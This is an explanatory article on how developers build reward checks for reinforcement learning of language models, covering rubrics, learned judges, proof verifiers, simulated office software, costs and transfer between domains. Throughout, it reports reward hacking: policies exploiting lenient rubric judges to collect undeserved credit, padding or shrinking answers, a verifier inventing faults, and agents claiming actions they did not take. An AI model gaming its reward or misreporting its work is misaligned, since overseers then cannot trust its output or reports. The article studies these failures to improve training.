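Hospital records of what happens to millions of patients can provide some ground truth. Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training, says it has taught a model to predict clinical events from doctors' notes, using outcomes that appear later in the same patient's record. No doctor has to label the data, but the records are incomplete. If a patient goes to another hospital with complications, the first hospital's records may look the same as if the patient had recovered.

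Predicting what will happen is also easier to check than recommending what to do. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter, from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 4% to 3% in mild ones. Doctors naturally give it mostly to the sickest patients:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients who got the drug | 80 | 20 | 80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.03 = 24.6 |
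| 100 patients who didn't | 20 | 80 | 20 × 0.40 + 80 × 0.04 = 11.2 |

The drug helps both groups, but the death rate is more than twice as high among patients who took it. Severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, which is called *confounding*. A policy rewarded for choosing treatments whose recipients survived would learn to withhold the drug. Developers can adjust for severity if the records include it, but doctors also respond to things they don't write down, such as how frail someone looks.

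A randomised trial avoids this by assigning the drug by chance, but it takes much longer and measures the average effect on a group. It can't show whether a particular patient would have lived without the drug, because each patient either takes it or doesn't.

Law has the same problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Many civil disputes settle, so no court decides who was right, and the settlement amount may depend on legal costs and how badly each side wants to avoid a trial. Even a ruling may take years and then change on appeal.

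Developers can pay experts for answers or rubrics, but experts disagree. Reviewers disputed about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Two specialists could judge each case separately, with a third deciding when they disagree. At a hypothetical fee of $100 per specialist per case and an 18% disagreement rate, each verdict would cost $218 on average, and 10,000 verdicts would cost about $2.2 million. A complicated legal case could cost more because it could take days rather than minutes to judge. The experts' verdicts may still differ from what would have happened to the patient or in court.

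### Building an environment for office work

Office work is easier to check when it leaves a definite record in a computer. Developers can build a *training environment*, a copy of the software in which a model can practise without affecting a real business. Suppose the task is to claim £84 for a taxi:

- The starting state is a copy of an expenses application with invented employees, receipts and earlier claims.
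- The tools let the model read the screen, click, type and open files.
- The final-state check reads the database when the model stops. It passes the attempt if there is one new claim with the right amount, category and receipt, and nothing else has changed.

The software then resets to the starting state for the next attempt. The check requires that nothing else has changed, because otherwise a model could pass after deleting a colleague's claim. The check still misses anything outside the database, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

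A single pass or fail is less informative on long tasks because it doesn't identify which step went wrong. Scale AI, which sells training data, offers tasks that require using software tools 50 to 100 times. NVIDIA suggests starting with pass-or-fail rewards and adding partial credit only for real progress, because too many small rewards can teach a model to satisfy a checklist without finishing the job. It also recommends scoring 50 to 100 attempts by hand before training to check whether the reward matches human judgement.

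### What environments and tasks cost

Few companies publish their prices. The best available figures come from Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. Several of them put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

Software replicas cost extra. According to SemiAnalysis, a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One person told Barber and Denain that a good replica of a complex product like Slack costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights make a deal roughly four to five times more expensive.

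These costs are less daunting when spread over many attempts. Suppose a developer pays $300,000 for a replica and $1,000 each for 300 tasks. The total is $600,000, or $2,000 per task. If the model attempts each task 1,000 times, the environment costs $2 per attempt. Computing can cost about as much. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* describes attempts of about 100,000 tokens, and each attempt would cost $1.50 at the price it uses. Mechanize expected computing costs to reach a few thousand dollars per task within a year, and argues that this justifies spending more on the tasks. The company sells such tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

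Tasks also become too easy as a model improves. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a developer may discard the task and need a harder one. But a new task can't be too hard, because a model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that the main difficulty is producing more tasks while keeping quality high. Contractors may secretly use language models to write tasks, and many replicas are too buggy to be useful.

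Demand has grown quickly, at least according to companies that benefit from it. In February 2026, a Scale AI product manager said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These figures cover one supplier, not the whole industry.

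NVIDIA says it trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, generating about 1.2 million attempts. Each verifier handled about 57,000 attempts on average, so a flaw in one could affect a lot of training. NVIDIA uses "verifier" to include language models acting as judges and human preference labels, so the 21 may not all be fixed rules.

### The domains compared

The costs in this table measure different things, so they are only a rough guide. Blank cells have no reliable figure.

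| Domain | Source of the check | Delay | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in a simulator | Simulator state | Almost none | Under $5 per million km | The simulator differs from real roads |
| Driving on real roads | Crash reports | Millions of miles for rare harms | | Too few serious crashes to measure |
| Mathematics | Answer key or formal proof | Seconds for a final answer | | Wrong keys, bad reasoning or a misstated theorem |
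| Code | Test suite | Seconds to minutes | Usually $200–$2,000 per task | Tests that are too strict or too weak |
| Question answering | Expert answers or people's preferences | Minutes to days | $200 prize per published HLE question | Wrong keys and persuasive wrong answers |
| Forecasting | The event itself | Often weeks or months | | Leaked outcomes and luck |
| Science with existing measurements | Shared archive | Almost none | | Gaps in what scientists have measured |
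| Science with new experiments | Laboratory instruments | Length of the experiment | | Faulty samples and features the instruments miss |
| Medicine | Patient records, trials or specialists | Up to years | | Confounding and missing outcomes |
| Law | Rulings or lawyers' opinions | Up to years, or no ruling at all | | Disagreement and unobserved alternatives |
| Office work | Final state of copied software | Seconds | Usually $200–$2,000 per task, plus about $20,000–$300,000 per replica | Side effects that the check misses |

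## Can an automatic checker be built for open-ended work?

An expenses claim leaves a record in a database that a program can inspect, but a medical answer or a legal memo leaves only text. Paying specialists to read every attempt in training would cost far too much, so developers use a learned judge, usually another language model. If they ask it for only a mark out of ten, the judge has to decide what matters in each answer. A *rubric* narrows the job by giving a written list of criteria, each of which a person or a learned judge scores separately.

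### Scoring a medical answer with a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of about 20,000 medical questions with a rubric for each. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg, with dangerously acidic blood, should get in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the acidity) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

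GPT-4o turned this reference answer into seven criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One version of the training weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The table applies these weights to two invented answers. One calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't show a calculation.

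| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows how the formula gives 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | First part only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidity is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | First part only | No |
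| Mentions the risks of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all seven criteria, 5.3. The safe answer gets 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. A strict judge gives the full-dose answer 1.7/5.3 = 0.32, but a judge that gives credit for the two half-met criteria gives it 2.7/5.3 = 0.51, so training would favour the dangerous answer over the safe one.

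Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their main test was HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which doctors had written rubrics. These are the scores on 1,000 conversations that the team kept out of training:

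| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answer, which raised the score by almost 8 points without any rubric. Turning the answer into a rubric added about 4 more. A rubric of this kind is therefore partly an answer key, so if 150 mEq were the wrong dose, one of the essential criteria would be wrong too. The weights seemed to matter less, since removing the labels in a separate comparison raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

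GPT-4o-mini also graded the main results, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't easily explain the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key. On that test, training with rubrics beat training with marks out of ten by up to 7% in relative terms.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one study in which combining rubric rewards with checkable rewards worked better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise invalid steps in mathematics, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, even when the final answer was right.

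### Using the probability of a reference answer

A reference answer can also provide a reward without a separate judge. In the method of Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, the model reasons about a question and gives an answer. A program then replaces this answer with the reference answer and records the probability that the model assigns to each word fragment of it. Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable, so the reward is

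average probability after the reasoning − average probability without it

and any negative result counts as 0. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a collision is "the driver on the main road". If the average probability of its fragments is 0.3 straight after the question and 0.8 after the reasoning, the reward is 0.5. Without the subtraction, reasoning would earn credit for answers that the model could have guessed from the question.

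Averaging matters because a single unexpected synonym can have a very low probability. In one example from the paper, three fragments have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes their product five times larger but raises their average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues trained without the average, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

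Training Qwen2.5-7B with the new reward on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics raised its average score on four general reasoning tests from 44.9% to 56.1%. Training with a rule-based comparison of answers reached 54.7%, and a rival method with a specially trained checking model reached 54.8%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new reward.

The checks differed more when the researchers compared each check's verdicts with people's. On 50 general questions, the rule-based check had a 61% chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. The chance was 69% for the trained checking model and higher still for the probability reward.

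This method suits short answers best. A good legal memo can take many forms, so sound reasoning might not make the exact wording of the reference memo more probable.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long factual answer may have no single reference answer, but a program can still compare its claims with published sources. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta used this comparison as a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine looks for evidence on each one, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

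Rewarding only the share of supported claims teaches a model to make fewer claims, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. Rewarding detail as well can lead to irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, a model that had to say who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore used three terms:

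reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

T is the number of claims, and F is the number that are supported. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

λ also determines how many unsupported claims the model can make in exchange for more detail. Compare an answer with ten supported claims out of ten and another with 30 out of 40. The first term favours the shorter answer, by 0.91 to 0.73. The second term is 2.40λ for the shorter answer and 3.43λ for the longer one. If R is the same for both, the longer answer gets the higher reward whenever λ is above about 0.17, despite its ten unsupported claims.

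The existing checking tool, VeriScore, was also too slow. It took about two minutes per answer, so checking eight attempts at each of the 4,000 training questions one after another would have taken 44 days. The team ran the searches and verdicts in parallel, which cut the time to less than five seconds per answer.

The share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and answers contained 23% more supported facts. A judge preferred the new answers to the original model's more than half the time. The team measured the final results with the original version of VeriScore, so mistakes that both versions make could have inflated the improvement.

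Other researchers have simplified the reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that fails the whole answer if it contradicts the documents found by a search and passes it otherwise. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a checklist of facts and a model that estimates whether claims are true. As with WebGPT's citations, all these rewards depend on the quality of their sources.

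### Training a model to check proofs

Terence Tao had doubted that anyone could hire enough people to grade proofs for training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead used a limited number of human grades to train a model that could do the grading.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A second model, the verifier, learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores.

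A verifier could earn the full reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 but inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a third model, again starting from expert ratings, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating, and the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that writes the proofs also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

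0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

If the model writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect, it gets a score of 0. If it accurately describes the proof's flaws instead, it gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model can therefore get the highest score by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The team had it examine each new proof many times, and the third model checked any faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely. Repetition helps because if one reading has a 10% chance of finding an error, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent readings will find it. But readings by the same model aren't fully independent, and it may miss some kinds of error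 every time.

In the final tests, the system began with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results and credited the system with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Proofs are an unusually favourable case, though, because a reader can find the errors by examining the argument itself, while someone checking a diagnosis may also need to examine the patient.

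### When a model writes the checker

Office and coding tasks often each need their own check, which developers can ask a language model to write. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) identifies several reasons why this is difficult. The model can explore the software and open its files while writing the check, but the finished checker runs later and has access only to the evidence that an attempt leaves behind. If that evidence is a database, the checker can't determine whether an agent asked a customer for permission before issuing a refund.

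The task description may not mention that the agent needs permission, since such rules are often in a company's policies. The model also can't test its checker on existing attempts, because nobody has tried the task yet.

Veritas gives the model a list of the evidence the checker will receive, a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine principles for writing checks. If the list has no evidence for a requirement, the model must report it as unchecked. The database takes priority over the conversation, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

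Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents, all using the same language model. The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement with the benchmarks' official checkers. A missing verdict counts as an error.

| Benchmark | Worst ordinary agent | Best ordinary agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
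| Terminal-Bench | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The researchers developed Veritas on tasks from the first two benchmarks, so the last two are fairer tests. Its agreement on those two was only moderate. When the ordinary agents did deliver a working checker, it erred mostly by rejecting correct work. All of these tasks already had an official checker, because the comparison required one, so the results don't show how well a model can check work that people have never managed to write a test for.

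*Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that have no official verdict. A model writes several candidate checkers, which score answers on a list of criteria. The researchers test the checkers by damaging an answer in one way, for example by removing required content or adding an unsupported claim. A good checker should score the original higher than the damaged version.

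The chosen checker is the one with the best result on its weakest type of damage. A checker with success rates of 80%, 80% and 75% on three types would beat one with 95%, 95% and 55%, although the second has a higher average. The chosen checker identifies a weakness in each new draft, the answering model revises the draft, and the checker decides which version to keep. After some tasks, the model proposes new checkers, which must beat the current one on the same tests to replace it.

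This process doesn't train any model. On six sets of open-ended tasks, the answers a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced with this process beat the answers it wrote directly in an average of 59% of comparisons. A larger model averaged 57%, where 50% would mean no improvement. These gains are modest, and the tests for choosing a checker cover only the kinds of damage that a person or a model came up with.

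### How accurate are the judges?

In a later Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models. They checked whether each judge agreed with the panel's majority on each rubric criterion. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: agrees | Medicine: wrongly gives credit | Science: agrees | Science: wrongly gives credit |
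|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The panel isn't ground truth either, but its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, is much less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B but also much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers still use weak judges.

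Average error rates can hide mistakes that recur on the same task. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared a judge with a database check on 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks. The judge accepted 10% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes. All four false acceptances came from one task, which the agent had attempted four times. Those attempts would receive identical rewards and so produce no update in training.

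Wang and Qi also found that a judge on their company's own platform did not follow part of its instructions. It was supposed to score training data lower when a few sources dominated, but it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. In this case, explicitly capping the score at 0.10 when one source supplied more than half of the data solved the problem. They recommend testing a judge by removing the property it is supposed to measure and seeing whether its score changes.

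### Choosing among several answers

A judge can also help after training, by choosing among several answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 37 models on nine tests. One model answers a question repeatedly until another accepts an answer. The gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the first model's usual accuracy. If a model is normally right 50% of the time and 65% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

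Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from being checked by a model from a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from their own family. They may also have already checked some of their work while answering. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

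Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most. This makes sense because a checker can redo a calculation, but reading an answer may not help it verify a fact it lacks.

In law, taking the most common of a model's answers was hard to improve on. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) compared this method with several judge models on five multiple-choice tests. Choosing with a judge improved the smallest model's results by about 1.4% on average, but the first judges tested did not help larger models. Larger judges with legal training did somewhat better.

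The main exception was a test with 32 options per question. With the largest answering model, the best method beat majority voting by a relative 12.4%, which was only about two percentage points because accuracy was around 20%. Votes spread out more when there are many options, and free-text answers may all differ. Judges may therefore still be useful for legal memos, even though majority voting does well on multiple-choice questions.

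### Higher scores, worse answers

Judging is harder during training because the policy adapts to the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is correct.

A bias that adds the same amount to every score has no effect, because the training step subtracts the group's average score. A preference for long answers affects training, because some attempts are longer than others and the policy can learn to write more. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between length and their probability reward, but the answers came from a model that hadn't trained on that reward and so couldn't have learned to exploit it.

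Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
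| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. The pattern was similar for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The most common mistake, in 33% of cases, was giving credit to an answer that met only one part of a criterion, which is how the full-dose answer could overtake the safe one. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

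A better judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that required an answer to include something, and every criterion had a positive weight. An extra sentence could therefore earn credit, while a mistake in it lost no credit unless another criterion covered it.

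### When an imperfect judge is good enough

An imperfect judge can still be useful in training. Random errors mainly slow learning, as they do with a faulty answer key, and even a judge with exploitable biases can help for a while. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on HealthBench, which was independent of both the training judge and the panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score rose to 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still rising. This suggests that at least part of the earlier improvement in *Rubrics as Rewards* was real, even though that paper used the weaker judge.

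Developers using a weak judge therefore can't rely on its scores to decide when to stop training, because those scores kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening difference between their scores suggests reward hacking, while a constant difference is harmless.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less compute and needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing it. In all four training runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest.

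The judge also needs information that the policy lacks. The more successful methods provided it through reference answers, search results or expert grades. By contrast, in the experiment where models learned to defend wrong answers, neither the policy nor the reward model had the full passages.

If the policy keeps improving, the judge may have to improve too, as DeepSeek's verifier did. The criteria also have to cover the errors that matter, including false statements and padding. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models and from questions with a reference answer or published sources. It is much less informative about disputed questions, where whoever writes the rubric would still have to pick a side.

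## Does training on checkable tasks improve performance on uncheckable ones?

If training on checkable tasks also improved performance on open-ended ones, developers wouldn't need a judge for every open-ended task. Karpathy describes this as a hope, and there are reasons to expect it. A model trained on mathematics may learn to plan its work, notice contradictions and correct earlier steps. These skills should also help it decide who had right of way in a collision when one driver's account doesn't fit the skid marks.

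The model may instead learn habits that suit only mathematics, such as looking for one short answer and assuming that the question contains all the information needed to answer it. It would then improve only on tasks similar to those it trained on.

### From mathematics to other tests with answer keys

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another to imitate a larger model's long solutions, after discarding those with wrong answers.

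| Test | Original model | Copying solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

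Both methods worked well for mathematics, but copying made the model worse at four of the other five tasks. Reinforcement learning improved all five, though the gains in following instructions and answering medical questions were small. Reinforcement learning probably did better because it trains the model on its own attempts and so changes less of how the model writes. Huan and colleagues found that the words whose ranking shifted most under reinforcement learning were logical ones such as "but" and "so", whereas copying also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

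Some of the larger gains may come from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. The original model scored only about 10% on planning and conversational questions, which suggests that it often didn't answer in the form the test expected. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. After a model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%, but copying examples was enough to reach 55%. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems where the model already presented its answers correctly before training, the score rose only from 83% to 88%.

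Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't improved elsewhere, although those trained by reinforcement learning usually transferred their gains better. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than copying did, but brought limited gains outside mathematics. Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which training for long reasoning made models worse at following instructions.

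In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, across six domains. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved much only with training on problems of the same kind.

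Training on harder problems sometimes transferred less well to other tasks. In one experiment, removing most of the easier mathematics problems from the training data raised a model's score on the AIME competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

All these experiments, including the one on medical exam questions, measured accuracy against answer keys or other automatic checks. They therefore show transfer from one checkable domain to another.

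### From mathematics to conversation and writing

Testing transfer to an uncheckable task has the same problem as training on one. If training on mathematics changes a model's advice about the collision, someone still has to decide whether the new advice is better. People can compare the old and new answers, but small studies miss modest improvements. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% for the new answers would be hard to tell from no preference. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,070 comparisons.

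Learned judges are cheaper, but Tu and colleagues warn that changing the random seed or the order of the options can shift scores by as much as the reported gains.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests so far in *Where and What to Reward?*, using learned judges. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the source of the prompts and the reward. They rewarded some copies for matching a recorded answer. For the others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing a recorded answer. The last two columns of the table show the results on open-ended requests, where a language model, Qwen2-72B, compared the copies' replies with another model's.

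| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Recorded answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many subjects | Recorded answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
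| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the model's replies to open-ended requests, which supports the idea that general habits carry over. However, the original model had not learned to act as an assistant, so part of the gain may have come from learning to give a complete reply at all. Training on conversation produced an AlpacaEval score twice as high as training on mathematics did. More checkable data might not close this gap, since a model that another team trained on 230,000 questions with recorded answers scored only 30.3%.

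Transfer from conversation to mathematics and programming was stronger. Training on conversation improved both about as much as mathematics training did, even though the model never saw a recorded answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may give higher scores to correct reasoning. Another possibility is that many kinds of training can draw out abilities the model already has. Recorded answers still helped with the hardest problems. On the AIME, the model scored 14.3% after mathematics training and 11.7% after conversation training.

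The team also trained a model on mathematics with recorded answers and then on conversation with the reward model. This model scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. Its AlpacaEval score was 48.8%, lower than with conversation training alone.

No people rated the replies. With a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the conversation-trained model still scored higher than the mathematics-trained one, but its lead on AlpacaEval fell from 31 points to 13. The reward model and both judges may share a bias toward certain kinds of answer. The difference on Arena-Hard remained after an adjustment for length and formatting.

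The evidence on creative tasks is weaker. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) describes models of three sizes that were trained on word associations and then tested on ten creativity tasks. Most scores changed little, and some got worse. The largest model's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 59.6% at matching captions to cartoons, a task with an answer key. When asked for unusual uses for objects, the middle-sized model gave answers that were slightly more creative but less coherent than before training.

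A learned judge may give a model a higher score when its writing gets worse. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that ordinary judges and model-written rubrics underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose.

In medicine, a better exam score may not mean better advice. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that checking only the final decision can reward a model for using a procedure that would fail if the case changed slightly. Law exams also leave out much of the work of finding the relevant facts, which lawyers have to do because clients rarely know which facts matter.

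### New ability or more dependable ability?

How far transfer can go depends partly on whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, training on mathematics can't give a model a legal skill that it doesn't already have in some form.

Researchers study this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

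pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is simply p. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at one but unable to solve the other:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as likely to be right on a single attempt. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

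*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

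Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to 25 school mathematics questions that the original model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR mostly helps models find solutions they could already produce. Copying a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ones. But copying also did damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that it can teach new skills while eroding old ones.

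Several replies dispute how the gains were measured or how the models were trained. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and Tu and colleagues report that this often makes the gains from RLVR look larger. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the developers of ProRL, a method of prolonged training, argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task.

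Cheng and colleagues found that the result depends on both the task and the model. On the AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues, training expanded the range of puzzles that models of both sizes could solve.

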